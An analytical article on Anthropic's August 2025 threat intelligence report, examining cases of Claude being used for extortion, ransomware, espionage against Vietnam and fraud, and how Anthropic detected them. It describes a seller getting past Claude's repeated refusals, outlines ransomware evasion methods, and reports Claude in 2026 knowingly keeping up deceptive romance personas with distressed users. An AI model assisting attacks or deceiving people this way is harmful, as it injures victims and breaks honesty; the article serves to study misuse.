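# Jacob Klein and Anthropic's August 2025 cases of AI-built ransomware and fraud

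## What did Anthropic report in August 2025, and how did it find the cases?

Anthropic is the American company that makes Claude, a family of AI models. People use Claude through a chat website, other companies' software, and Claude Code, a coding agent that can write and run code and use tools on the user's own computer. On 27 August 2025, Anthropic published its *Threat Intelligence Report*, by Alex Moix, Ken Lebedev and Jacob Klein. The 25-page report describes ten cases of people using these products for crime and espionage.

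Klein heads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, which finds, investigates and describes the people behind attacks or misuse. According to his RSA Conference speaker profile, *Jacob Klein*, he built the trust and safety organisation at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Before that, he was a strategic threat intelligence manager at Google, where he designed the company's approach to countering violent extremism. His time at Google included the 2020 US election and the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the training organisation SANS.

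According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the team spots worrying activity on Claude, works out what the user was doing and (where the evidence allows) who the user is, bans the accounts, and passes the findings to the people who build Claude's safeguards and sometimes to governments. In its preceding report, *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), Anthropic called this work a "safety net" for harms that its standard detection had missed.

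### The ten cases

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for restoring them. Some ransomware developers sell or rent it, along with the tools to control it, to other criminals who carry out the attacks. This business is called ransomware-as-a-service. Buyers want ransomware that gets past endpoint detection and response (EDR), the security software that watches a computer for malicious behaviour. They may also buy a crypter, a tool that disguises a malicious program so that security software does not recognise it.

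In the fraud cases, a stealer log is a file of passwords, browsing data and other details that malware has taken from an infected computer. Carding is the testing, sale and use of stolen payment cards. A synthetic identity is a false identity that combines real and invented personal details. MITRE ATT&CK, which comes up in the Vietnamese case, is a public catalogue of attackers' techniques; its 2025 version groups them into 14 tactics, or goals. GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's numbered label for an actor it has seen abusing AI.

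| Case | What the actor used Claude for | How Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|
| Data extortion (GTG-2002) | Breaking into networks, sorting stolen data, writing ransom notes | Manual threat hunting |
| North Korean remote workers | Getting and keeping technology jobs under false identities | Public reporting and shared intelligence |
| Ransomware seller (GTG-5004) | Writing ransomware to sell to other criminals | Not stated |
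| Chinese operation against Vietnamese infrastructure | Help with 12 of the 14 ATT&CK tactics | Manual threat hunting |
| North Korean malware campaign | Nothing: the actor sent no prompts | Automatic ban |
| Russian-speaking malware developer | Writing malware that evades detection | Clio, an analysis tool |
| Stealer log analysis | Profiling victims from stolen data | Not stated |
| Carding store | Improving a service that checks and resells stolen cards | Not stated |
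| Romance scam bot | Writing emotionally persuasive messages | Independent researcher's tip |
| Synthetic identity service | Building parts of the service | Not stated |

In one of the two best-known cases, a criminal used Claude Code to steal data from organisations and extort them by threatening to publish it. The criminal targeted at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude Code scanned for weak points, harvested passwords, helped decide which data to take and analysed the victims' finances to set ransom demands, which sometimes exceeded $500,000. Anthropic gives no figure for what the victims paid, if they paid at all.

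The North Korean workers used Claude to make up work histories, pass technical interviews and then do the programming they had been hired for, earning money for a regime under international sanctions. About 80% of their use of Claude was consistent with already holding a job. Anthropic judged that they could not write basic code or professional English without help. North Korea used to put such workers through years of specialised training, and Anthropic concluded that AI had removed this bottleneck.

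Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Thwarts Hacker Attempts to Misuse Claude AI for Cybercrime* (2025) reported the day after publication that Anthropic's internal systems had stopped the attacks. That fairly describes only one case in the table, the North Korean malware campaign. The operation against Vietnam ran for nine months, and GTG-5004 had been on criminal forums since at least January.

### The general claims

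Anthropic drew four conclusions from these cases. AI agents now carry out attacks themselves, whereas earlier models only advised on them. AI makes sophisticated cybercrime easier, so people with few technical skills have done things that would once have taken years of training, such as developing ransomware. Criminals use AI throughout their operations, from profiling victims to running automated services. Fraudsters in particular use it at every stage, including analyzing stolen data and creating false identities.

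The claim about barriers has the largest consequences because it concerns who is able to commit these crimes. If AI lowers the skill barrier, meaning the knowledge and training a crime requires, more people become able to commit it, whereas AI that only saves existing offenders time doesn't add new ones. Not all ten cases bear on this claim, since Anthropic credits the Chinese actor and the Russian-speaking developer with real expertise.

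The company also wrote that the cases "likely reflect consistent patterns of behaviour across all frontier AI models", meaning the most capable models of the day from any developer. This is plausible, because writing malware or romantic messages isn't peculiar to Claude, but it is an extrapolation, since Anthropic can't see conversations with its competitors' models. The best direct support in the report is the romance scam bot, which offered its customers several companies' models. Anthropic's own researchers had been more careful a few months earlier in *Clio*, where Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) cautioned that patterns in Claude traffic may not carry over to other AI systems, whose abilities and users can differ considerably.

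### What a model provider can see

Anthropic can see what users type to Claude and what Claude answers. It also has account data, such as when and from which internet address someone signed up, and can connect activity across the chat website, Claude Code and the programming interface that lets software call Claude. When an attacker uses Claude Code, the results of the agent's commands also go back to the model. This is presumably why the description of the extortion campaign, in which the agent worked inside victims' networks, is so detailed.

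This vantage point is unusual because a security firm typically sees malware only after it has reached somebody's computer, without the author's drafts and failed attempts. Anthropic made a similar point about influence operations in September 2026, in remarks carried by the radio station WDBO. It said social media companies can detect such an operation once posts are circulating, but "we may see it on Claude while the operation is still being built."

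Claude's logs do not show whether a ransomware package was sold or whether the buyer used it on a hospital, unless someone mentions it to Claude. In three of the four cases in its April 2025 report, Anthropic had not confirmed that the tools or scams succeeded in the real world. For the August report, the team filled some of this gap with outside evidence, such as advertisements on criminal forums, but an advertisement does not prove that a sale took place.

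Logs are also a poor guide to uplift, which is how much more an actor achieves with AI than the same actor would without it. Someone who asks Claude to write an encryption routine may be unable to write one, or may simply not feel like it. The logs also don't show whether the actor could have turned to a hired programmer, leaked ransomware code or a rival's chatbot. When Anthropic writes that an actor "appears" dependent on Claude, it is inferring this from the questions the actor asked and how the actor coped when something broke. An investigator who has read months of such questions may well be right, but nobody observed what the actor could do without AI.

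Outsiders have less evidence than the investigators did, because the prompts and ransom notes printed in the report are labelled "simulated" and the prompts are not the criminals' own words. Anthropic said in the accompanying announcement that its threat intelligence team made the ransom note as an illustration after analysing files from the real operation. There are good reasons not to print working attack instructions or victims' details, but a reader who wants to check whether the North Korean workers really could not code has only Anthropic's imitation of their questions. The screenshots of forum advertisements are genuine, but they show what sellers offered and little about how they made it.

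### How the cases came to light

Most of Anthropic's monitoring is automatic. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that the company runs classifiers, which are versions of Claude prompted or trained to recognise particular kinds of violation during a conversation. The classifiers can steer Claude's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it. Anthropic also summarises individual interactions and then examines an account's summaries together, to catch conduct that looks harmless in any single interaction.

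The threat intelligence team looks for what these systems may miss. Its investigators compare an account's activity with normal usage, check outside reports against Anthropic's own records, and watch hacker forums and messaging channels. In this work, called threat hunting, a person starts from a suspicion and investigates it. Anthropic found both the extortion campaign and the Vietnamese operation through what it calls "ad hoc" hunting. After the extortion case, it began building a dedicated classifier and a second detection method so that its standard pipeline would catch similar behaviour, which suggests that the pipeline had missed this case.

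Analysts can use Clio, which found the Russian-speaking developer, without suspecting anything in particular. A model first summarises each conversation, for instance by topic. Software then converts the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and groups similar ones. A model gives each group a title and description, and the groups go into a hierarchy that an analyst can browse without reading the underlying chats. Tamkin and colleagues tested the method on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew, and it recovered the right category 94% of the time.

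In ordinary research runs, Clio discards any group that comes from too few accounts, to protect privacy. For safety work, Anthropic switches that filter off and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results back to individual accounts. Staff review suspicious groups by hand, and Anthropic does not ban anyone on Clio's output alone. In one early success, Clio found a set of accounts that all asked for search-engine keywords on the same subject. None of the conversations broke the rules individually, but together they were a coordinated abuse of the service.

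Tamkin and colleagues also wrote that Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns, such as one example of extreme misuse, and that it cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. It is therefore a little surprising that Clio led Anthropic to a single developer. This was probably because the developer returned to Claude repeatedly to refine the same kind of code, which left many similar conversations to group. Someone who asked one dangerous question and left would be much harder to find this way. Clio's safety runs also excluded, by design, certain trusted organisations whose contracts bar Anthropic from retaining their data. Anthropic has since worked on that problem, and Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, reported on a new system that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse.

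Anthropic found other cases through leads from outside the company. The lead on the romance scam bot came from an independent researcher who had written about it on the site Frank on Fraud. For the North Korean workers, Anthropic started from public reporting and then found more accounts by privately exchanging intelligence with partners.

The automatic ban concerned a different North Korean group, part of a campaign that security researchers call Contagious Interview. Its members pose as recruiters and send software developers fake job offers and coding tests with malware hidden inside. On 22 October 2024 they created four Claude accounts, using internet addresses and domains that Google and the security firm Silent Push had already tied to North Korea. Anthropic's systems banned two of the accounts immediately. The group abandoned the other two and never sent a prompt from any of the four.

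This is a clear example of automatic blocking, though it owed a lot to the group's carelessness in reusing known infrastructure. Anthropic guessed what the group wanted from Claude based on the campaign's earlier habits. The group continued its campaign after the ban, developing new malware and, by outside researchers' count, compromising more than 140 victims. The ban doesn't show whether members switched to another model or returned to Claude from an address not linked to the group.

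### Why the cases cannot show how common misuse is

A criminal appeared in the report only if they chose Claude over other models, left a trace that a classifier, an investigator or an outsider noticed, and seemed to the team worth writing about. Each step affects which kinds of criminals appear. A beginner who needs help with everything leaves much more incriminating evidence than an expert who asks Claude one narrow technical question a month. The detected cases could therefore include a larger share of dependent beginners than the criminal population does, even if nobody chose them for that reason.

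Anthropic selects the cases it publishes. In April 2025 it described its examples as "representative of broader patterns", and in the next sentence said it had selected them because they clearly illustrated emerging trends. A case that illustrates a trend well is usually more striking than the average one, so it is not necessarily representative. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is more explicit, describing its cases as the most notable and novel the company has identified and saying that they "aren't typical misuse".

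The obvious denominator for the ten cases is the number of accounts Anthropic bans, which Anthropic (2025) put at 690,000 for the first half of 2025. But that total covers every kind of violation, and the company does not break it down by type of crime. Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million bans for the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. This sixteenfold increase over a year does not show that crime rose by the same amount, because the later figures explicitly include breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on which countries may use Claude, and ban counts also grow when a company gets better at catching people.

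A later study by some of the same people comes closer to a systematic count. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. They chose these accounts, a subset of those banned, because they had enough detail about each one to classify its techniques. They acknowledge that better detection may account for part of the rise.

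## How did a seller with limited skills make ransomware with Claude?

A seller based in the United Kingdom, whom Anthropic later labelled GTG-5004, first advertised ransomware on the dark web on 17 January 2025. The seller later advertised on at least three criminal forums, sometimes with a video demonstration, and took enquiries through an encrypted email service and a hidden website on the anonymity network Tor. The seller claimed the products were "for educational and research use only", but advertised to criminals and privately offered to disguise their malware.

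The seller offered the ransomware itself for $400 and a full kit, with a web console and tools for controlling infected computers, for $800. A crypter for Windows 10 and 11, which disguises malware from security software, cost $1,200. The seller called it "FUD", criminal slang for fully undetectable. Anthropic's announcement described all three products as ransomware packages that "were sold" for $400 to $1,200, but the crypter wasn't ransomware, and the full report documents offers, not sales. Since the crypter cost three times as much as the ransomware, the seller presumably thought buyers would have more trouble evading security software than encrypting files.

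Anthropic calls this ransomware-as-a-service, though it was a modest version of the business. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) explains that established services charge a subscription or take a share of the ransoms. It cites LockBit, which accounted for 44% of ransomware incidents worldwide in 2022. GTG-5004 asked for flat prices, and Anthropic mentions no share of the proceeds. None of the three products would have broken into a network, so the buyer still needed a way in, such as a stolen password.

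### What the software was said to do

According to Anthropic, the ransomware searches a computer's drives and any shared network folders it can reach, prioritizing users' own folders. It encrypts only the first 256 kilobytes of each file, which is much faster than encrypting everything and still stops most files from opening. It encrypts the files with a fast cipher and manages the keys with RSA, a method that uses one key to lock and a different key to unlock. This lets an attacker keep the unlocking key off the victim's machine. A separate program restores the files after the victim has paid.

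Many EDR products monitor a program by placing checkpoints in the Windows code it calls to do things like open a file or start another program. GTG-5004's ransomware avoids these checkpoints by sending its requests directly to the core of Windows. It also hides suspicious text in its code, checks whether an analyst is examining it, and can run inside a legitimate program without leaving its own file on the disk.

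To block recovery, the ransomware deletes shadow copies, the snapshots Windows uses to restore earlier versions of files. A backup on a disconnected drive would survive this. Buyers of the full kit manage victims through the console, which communicates with infected machines over Tor.

These are the usual parts of modern ransomware, and security researchers already had names for the evasion methods. Anthropic's word "novel" is fair if it means the code was new, but nothing in the description is a new kind of attack. Anthropic also calls the ransomware "capable" but doesn't say whether its analysts ran it or only read the code.

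### How the seller developed it

Anthropic divides the development into three stages. The software began with basic encryption and some evasion. The seller then added defences against analysis and the features that prevent recovery. The latest versions had infrastructure for controlling infected computers and more advanced ways of delivering the malware, such as hiding it inside other programs.

Anthropic attributes this progress to "continued directional prompting". The seller kept telling Claude what to add or change, and Claude supplied the code. Anthropic doesn't say whether the idea of deleting shadow copies in the next version came from the seller or from Claude. It also doesn't date the stages or name the Claude model, so it's unclear how much of the software existed on 17 January, or how much of that early version Claude had written. Anthropic says the seller used Claude to develop,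 market and distribute the ransomware, but it gives details only about development.

In a video that Anthropic released about the report, Klein and Moix recalled that Claude refused many times before writing the pieces of code the seller wanted. Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, hosts a partial transcript. The refusals slowed the seller down, but the seller got round them with persistence and perhaps some cunning, neither of which requires being able to program.

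The team also traced the forum advertisements to activity on the account. This is probably the strongest evidence in the case, because it connects the person asking Claude for malware with a person offering malware for sale. It ruled out an innocent explanation, such as a security researcher building ransomware to test defences.

### How dependent was the seller on Claude?

People sold ransomware long before they had AI to write it, but Anthropic gave this seller three pages because the seller seemed unable to make the product alone. Anthropic describes a "seemingly complete dependency on AI to develop functional malware". Without Claude, the seller did not appear able to implement or fix encryption, defences against analysis or the manipulation of Windows internals (the workings of the system beneath ordinary programs). The announcement describes the seller slightly more generously, as a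 cybercriminal with "only basic coding skills".

Anthropic's wording becomes firmer as the account goes on. In the findings, Anthropic writes that the seller "appears" unable to do these things, but under implications it refers to "actors who cannot independently implement basic encryption", in the plural and without the hedge. Most of the text between the two passages lists the software's features, which are not evidence of what the seller could have written alone.

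Chat records can support a judgement about a user's skill. An investigator might notice that the user asks for results ("make it faster") but never for a particular method, or asks what a basic term means after months of work on the subject. How the user troubleshoots is probably the best guide. When code fails, a competent programmer will sometimes spot the fault or at least suggest where to look, while someone who pastes in every error message and asks for a fix probably can't.

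This may be what Anthropic saw, since it specifically mentions troubleshooting. But it published no prompts from this case, not even simulated ones like those it made for the case of the North Korean workers. Readers therefore can't tell whether the seller struggled with simple things or only with the hardest parts of Windows, which most professional programmers would also find difficult.

"Complete" dependency is also hard to establish from chats alone, because they leave out anything the seller wrote unaided or got elsewhere. Investigators could learn more by comparing the finished product with the code in the conversations, but Anthropic doesn't report such a comparison.

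Anthropic had described a low-skilled malware author before GTG-5004. Its April 2025 report included a novice with limited formal coding skills who was building tools for remote access and doxing (exposing someone's private information). The novice added facial recognition and dark web scanning to one toolkit, which probably began as someone else's ready-made software, and turned a simple script generator into a graphical program for producing malware that security software would miss. The novice progressed much as GTG-5004 did, but Anthropic reported no sales and had not confirmed that anyone used the malware.

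Anthropic drew different lessons from the two cases. In April it wrote that AI could help novices learn faster and progress to serious crime sooner. In August it wrote that technical competence is "outsourced rather than acquired". Someone who has learned from Claude keeps that knowledge after Anthropic bans the account, so they depend less on finding another model than someone who only outsourced the work. The evidence on GTG-5004 seems to fit the August description better, but Anthropic did not test what the seller had learned.

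### What Anthropic left out, and what it did next

Anthropic identifies no buyers or victims and gives no figure for the seller's income. It writes that the seller was "successfully marketing" the ransomware, which could mean anything from steady sales to a few replies on a forum.

It also gives no test results against security products, although it says such tools "can bypass EDR solutions". A later case shows why those results matter. SC Media's *AI accelerates development of ransomware toolkit with EDR evasion capabilities* reports that the security firm Sophos discovered a ransomware toolkit whose developer used the coding tool Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Opus, and tested it against products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. The AI agents first reported a high failure rate. After more work the evasion modules supposedly succeeded almost every time, but ZeroFox, another security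 firm, said the recorded test output did not necessarily support this. The evidence for GTG-5004's claim to be undetectable is weaker still, because it comes from an advertisement rather than a test.

The August report does not estimate the uplift or offer a method for estimating it. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic tried to measure uplift by asking how AI changed the speed, scale and depth of an actor's operations.

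No arrest, confirmed victim or independent analysis of a sample appears to have followed. The AI Incident Database covers several cases from the August report in *Incident 1201*. As of July 2026, that entry listed only Anthropic's announcement and two news articles about it. The entry includes "consumers targeted by ransomware" among those allegedly harmed, but Anthropic had not identified anyone whose files this ransomware encrypted.

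This silence is only weak evidence that nobody used the software. A victim would have dealt with the buyer and might never have heard of the seller. Anthropic's account also includes no file hashes, the digital fingerprints that analysts use to check whether two files are identical. Without a hash or a sample, an outside analyst who recovered ransomware from an attack would struggle to link it to GTG-5004.

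Anthropic banned the account, alerted its partners and introduced new methods for detecting when users upload, modify or generate malware. A ban cuts off further help from Claude but doesn't erase the code the seller already has or take down the advertisements. The new detection methods could do more, since they apply to every user, though Anthropic has published no figures on how well they work.

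Detecting misuse from uploads is particularly difficult because innocent people upload malware too. In the video, the team described web developers who find a strange file on a malfunctioning server and ask Claude what it is. Claude tells them it's malware and helps them clean up the server. Treating every such upload as an offence would punish the victims of attacks, so detection has to depend on what the user wants done with the file.

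### The Russian-speaking developer

Anthropic also used the "no-code" label for a very different developer, who worked in Russian and English and understood Windows internals, assembly programming (writing instructions at the level of the processor) and modern evasion techniques. Anthropic judged that this developer still "relied heavily on Claude for implementation", through the chat website, the programming interface and Claude Code.

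The product was malware for spying and stealing data. It could take screenshots, send data out and receive commands through the messaging app Telegram. It could insert itself into another program before that program had fully started, and check whether it was running in an analyst's test environment. The developer disguised it as Zoom or cryptocurrency trading software, and apparently found victims through fake downloads of these applications. The developer used repeated sessions with Claude to make the malware more reliable and better at evading detection.

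"No-code" is a poor name for this case because it usually describes tools that let people build software without programming, for instance by arranging blocks on a screen. The developer may have typed little of the code, but could presumably read it, judge it and ask for a specific technique. An experienced programmer who delegates the typing saves time, possibly a lot of it, but isn't making up for a lack of skill. The label suits GTG-5004 better, although Anthropic credits that seller with basic coding skills. "AI-written malware" would describe both cases without implying how skilled the developer was.

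The contrast makes Anthropic's judgement of GTG-5004 more believable. The same team looked at two people who were both getting Claude to write evasive Windows malware and called one knowledgeable and the other dependent, so it wasn't treating every request for code as a sign of ignorance.

There is better evidence that the expert's malware left the developer's computer. Samples appeared on VirusTotal, a website where people submit suspicious files for many antivirus programs to scan, within two hours of Claude generating the code. The submissions came from Russia, the UK and Ukraine, and Anthropic took them as a sign of "potential active deployment". That is a reasonable reading, particularly given the three countries, but security researchers also use VirusTotal, and a developer might upload a new sample to see which antivirus programs recognise it. A developer could easily do that within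 two hours, which is little time for a victim to download a fake application, become suspicious and submit the file.

GTG-5004's ransomware is easy to confuse with PromptLock, which the security firm ESET (2025) announced as "the first AI-powered ransomware" on 27 August 2025, the day Anthropic published its report. PromptLock was a research prototype that Raz and colleagues at New York University had uploaded to VirusTotal during testing without clearly marking it as academic work, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*. ESET had said from the start that it considered PromptLock a proof of concept, and on 3 September it added a note that the researchers had been in touch. NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* confirms that the prototype doesn't work outside the laboratory. GTG-5004 had Claude write ransomware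 in advance, and Anthropic describes no AI in the finished product, whereas PromptLock contains prompts for a language model, which generates the malicious code during the attack. Raz and colleagues explicitly left EDR evasion out of their design, so their prototype doesn't show whether GTG-5004's ransomware could get past security software.

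## What did the Vietnam intruders and the fraud services use Claude for?

Anthropic wrote only about a page on the Chinese operation against Vietnam and about a page on each of the four fraud cases. Where it assessed the operators' skill, it rated them well above GTG-5004, the ransomware seller, so Claude probably helped them more by saving time than by supplying skills they lacked.

### The campaign against Vietnam

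For nine months, a Chinese-speaking actor used Claude to help attack Vietnamese telecommunications companies, government databases and agricultural management systems. Anthropic describes Claude's roles as technical adviser, code developer, security analyst and operational consultant. Claude helped write programs that scanned Vietnamese internet addresses and programs that tested websites' upload forms for weaknesses by sending them unexpected files. It also helped the actor break into WordPress sites, crack passwords faster, and exploit flaws in the core of the Linux operating system to gain more control over a machine. The actor also had Claude study the scan results, plan how to move between computers inside a network, and set up chains of relay servers to hide the source of the attacks.

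By Anthropic's count, Claude helped the actor with 12 of the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK. Anthropic doesn't name the 12, and its list of activities doesn't mention copying data out of a network or keeping access to one, which are both ATT&CK tactics. This gap is noticeable because Anthropic thinks the operation was probably meant to collect intelligence. The count shows how widely the actor used Claude, but one question about a tactic could count as much as a month of work on it. The count also doesn't mean that Claude carried out the attacks. Anthropic calls Claude an "assistant" to this actor and, unlike in the extortion case, doesn't mention it running commands on victims' systems.

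It's unclear how far the intruders got. In the full report, Anthropic writes that the actor "appears to have compromised" major telecommunications providers, as well as the databases and agricultural systems. In the announcement, Anthropic mentions only "an attempt to compromise Vietnamese telecommunications infrastructure". The announcement covers the case in half a sentence, so its wording may be loose, and the full report is probably closer to what the investigators believed. But the full report doesn't give the number of victims, describe any stolen data or explain why the break-ins appeared to have succeeded. Claude's logs might have contained strong evidence, such as database records that the actor pasted in for analysis, or only the actor's claim that an attack had worked.

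No Vietnamese company or agency appears to have confirmed the intrusions publicly, which isn't surprising, since companies and governments often keep breaches quiet. The Hacker News (2025), a cybersecurity news site, repeated the case without adding any evidence from Vietnam. Anthropic published no dates, internet addresses or samples of the tools, so a Vietnamese network operator would have had little to compare with its own records. Anthropic shared intelligence with "relevant authorities" but doesn't say whether any were Vietnamese. It also added monitoring and presumably banned the accounts, although it doesn't mention a ban.

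Anthropic called the actor Chinese because it wrote mainly in Chinese and asked Claude to do the same, used methods that Anthropic associates with China's advanced hacking groups, and chose targets that matched Chinese strategic interests in Southeast Asia. The language is good evidence that the actor spoke Chinese, but not that it worked for a government. The targets would interest a state, but criminals also steal telecommunications and government records to sell. The methods might settle the question, but Anthropic doesn't say what was distinctively Chinese about them.

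Anthropic had much more information about a different Chinese-speaking espionage group, which it described in its September 2026 report. It named the city where the operators probably lived, identified two of them as undergraduates, and described one student's internship at a Chinese security company. The group scouted foreign governments, but Anthropic found that all its hands-on intrusions were against victims inside China. A Chinese-speaking hacker's interest in foreign governments therefore doesn't always mean that the hacker is breaking into them for Beijing.

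Anthropic said the actor in the Vietnamese case was skilled in Windows, Linux, web applications and databases. Someone with those skills could presumably have written a scanner or run a password cracker unaided. Claude probably helped mainly by speeding up the work, and gave some help in whichever of these areas the actor knew least, but Anthropic doesn't estimate how much longer the campaign would have taken without it.

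### From stolen data to money

Anthropic presents the four fraud cases as parts of an "end-to-end fraud supply chain" that begins with stolen data and ends with money. The cases illustrate different stages of such a chain, but Anthropic doesn't show that the four operators knew each other or that any data passed between them.

One member of a Russian-speaking hacking forum used Claude to work out which victims were worth pursuing, a task facing any criminal with thousands of stealer logs. The member used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to outside data and tools. The system processed files about each infected computer and the websites its owner visited. It sorted the sites into categories such as social media, games and the dark web, ranked the victim's interests by how often they visited the sites, and looked for habits that might leave them open to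 further attack.

The only direct evidence Anthropic published is a screenshot of the actor's demonstration on the forum. Anthropic mentions no victim who was later attacked using a profile. It credits the actor with "advanced data processing capabilities", which seems generous, because counting visits and labelling websites are fairly simple tasks. Its account also repeats, word for word, a sentence about refining "evasion techniques" from the case of the Russian-speaking malware developer. Evasion makes sense for malware, but not for a program that reads files the criminal already has. The sentence is probably a copying mistake, so it is poor evidence of this actor's skill.

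Stolen card details lose most of their value once the bank cancels the card, so shops that sell them first test whether the cards still work. A Spanish-speaking operator used Claude Code to maintain and improve an invite-only website that tested and resold stolen cards. Claude Code helped build a system that spread the tests across three outside checking services and switched automatically when one stopped working. The system also spaced out the tests to make them harder to detect.

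Anthropic describes this operator as technically sophisticated, but also says the work would typically require teams of skilled developers. The second claim is doubtful, because legitimate websites often switch between outside services in this way, for example when a payment processor fails, and one competent programmer could probably build the system. If the operator was as capable as Anthropic thinks, Claude Code mainly saved time or a programmer's wages. Anthropic says the store operated "at scale" but gives no figures for cards tested, cards sold or money made.

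Anthropic wrote only one sentence about the synthetic identity service, saying that an actor launched a working service and used Claude for "various components" of the infrastructure. In the report as it stood on 28 August 2025, the day after publication, the rest of the case is copied word for word from the carding case, including a profile of someone who "operated a carding service". Readers therefore can't tell what Claude built, how skilled the operator was or whether anyone used the identities. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a corrected version.

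The Hacker News repeated the mistake, reporting that the synthetic identity service rotated between three card checkers, a detail that belongs to the carding store. The mistake also weakens the conclusions Anthropic drew from "these four cases collectively", because only three of them contain any real evidence. The case of the North Korean workers still supports Anthropic's broader claim that criminals use AI to create false identities.

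### The romance scam bot

In a romance scam, someone pretends to fall in love with a victim online and then asks for money. The bot in Anthropic's report worked inside Telegram, writing messages for different stages of a scam and providing pictures. Its operators aimed it at people in the United States, Japan and Korea, and advertised Claude as a "high EQ model", meaning one with high emotional intelligence.

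This is the best documented of the four fraud cases, because the bot's users typed their requests into a Telegram channel that outsiders could read. FrankonFraud's slide presentation *SUPER-AI Scammers ChatGPT* (June 2025) collects examples. Users asked for compliments, for face swaps and for a picture to show they had been in hospital. One wanted an English translation of a Chinese message to a man called Peter. The writer missed their conversations, warned him that too little rest would raise his blood pressure, praised his daughter's looks, and looked forward to going to the supermarket with him.

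FrankonFraud's *How ChatGPT Helps Scammers Execute Killer Fraud Schemes* gives another example, which looks more like a scam in progress. An elderly man had said that his daughter wanted him to move to California so she could help him, but he didn't want to get in her way. The apparent scammer asked the bot how to answer, and it wrote a reply about the man's "deep fatherly love".

These requests are good evidence that people used the bot to deceive others, but not that anyone lost money. The figures for the bot's size don't show losses either. Anthropic reported over 10,000 monthly users, while Frank on Fraud reported more than 81,000 channel members in one article and more than 131,000 in another. People can join a channel and never use the bot, which may explain much of the gap between members and users. The bot was also free, so some users may simply have wanted ChatGPT or Claude in a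 country where the companies don't offer them. Anthropic says the operators marketed the bot specifically for romance scams, which makes this less likely to explain most of the use, but it didn't estimate how many users were scammers.

FrankonFraud wrote only that the romance bot "claims to use" Claude and ChatGPT. Such claims can be false. Anthropic later found a group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. However, Anthropic states that the romance bot did use Claude, which it could check against its own records.

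Anthropic doesn't assess how skilled the bot's operators were, but it argues that the bot lowered a barrier for its customers, who could send persuasive messages in a foreign language without the awkward phrasing that often gives scammers away. Similarly, according to FrankonFraud, OpenAI identified a scam network, probably based in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to write messages in six languages, including Swahili and Haitian Creole. Free translation software long predated these cases, so the chatbots probably helped more with deciding what to write and getting the tone right than with translation. Nobody tested whether victims found Claude's messages more convincing than a scammer's own.

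### What had changed by September 2026

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described a network of more than 20 fake dating apps as a "cousin" of the Telegram bot. The China-based studio behind them, GTG-15001, targeted people in the United States and told them that everyone on the apps was human. During two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented characters and wrote about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, or roughly 90 per person. Users got a limited number of messages and matches, and paid for more.

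About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to do things Claude couldn't, such as appear on a live video call or follow a user back on social media. A smaller model from another company gave these workers three possible replies, and they tapped one. The apps also invented likes and visitors, and tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

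The biggest difference from 2025 was that Claude held the conversations itself. A scammer using the Telegram bot had to ask for each message and send it on, which limited how many victims one person could manage. On the dating apps, Claude answered thousands of people without anyone approving the replies.

The 2026 figures are also closer to a count of victims, because the 25,000 people on the dating apps were the ones the studio was deceiving, while the Telegram bot's 10,000 monthly users included the scammers. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 25,000 paid or how much they spent. Losing money on chat credits is different from sending your savings to someone you believe loves you, so the figures don't show that romance scams as a whole had become more costly.

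Anthropic writes that the deception wasn't visible in any single exchange, because the studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app. This is a little generous to Claude, since the same instructions told it never to reveal that it was automated and to deflect requests for video calls, which should at least have raised suspicion. In a small number of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character, including when users disclosed serious illness or acute distress.

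The studio behind the dating apps clearly employed competent developers, since it could build more than 20 apps, disguise the similarities between them and hide features from Apple's and Google's reviewers. Anthropic didn't rate the studio's skill and found no new misuse techniques in the apps.

The carding shop in the September report belonged to a French-speaking operator with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. The operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and access keys that developers had left there. Anthropic found that the operator used these credentials, along with access tokens stolen from users of the code-hosting site GitHub, to carry out most of the confirmed breaches. The shop's web address imitated the French national police. It sold card records with the cardholders'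 personal details and a map of their addresses.

In 2025 Anthropic had described a carding store without saying where its cards came from. The French-speaking operator both broke into organisations and ran a card shop, so this case covers several links that Anthropic had earlier illustrated with separate criminals. It is still unclear whether the shop's cards came from the operator's own break-ins. The operator also kept working on the shop with an AI access key stolen from a victim, so somebody else was paying for the AI.

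The operator's skill is hard to judge. Searching 1.8 million apps took some engineering, but the operator also exposed the address of one of their own servers and several tokens that controlled their Telegram bots. Anthropic says that people in this collective often may not have understood the systems they broke into and left the details to the AI, which fits its general claim that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks.

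Outsiders can check more of the 2026 cases than of the 2025 ones. For the dating apps, Anthropic listed web domains, brand names and a server address that other investigators can look for. It published nothing comparable in August 2025 for the Spanish-speaking operator's carding store or the synthetic identity service.

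## Do the cases show that AI lowers the skill needed for cybercrime?

The claim that AI makes cybercrime easier could mean that novices can now commit crimes that used to take training, that a skilled criminal can do the work of a team, or that cybercrime as a whole is changing. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a few novices could learn to produce ransomware without noticeably changing the number of victims.

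Half of Anthropic's ten August 2025 cases are about people who already had skills.

| What the case could show | Cases |
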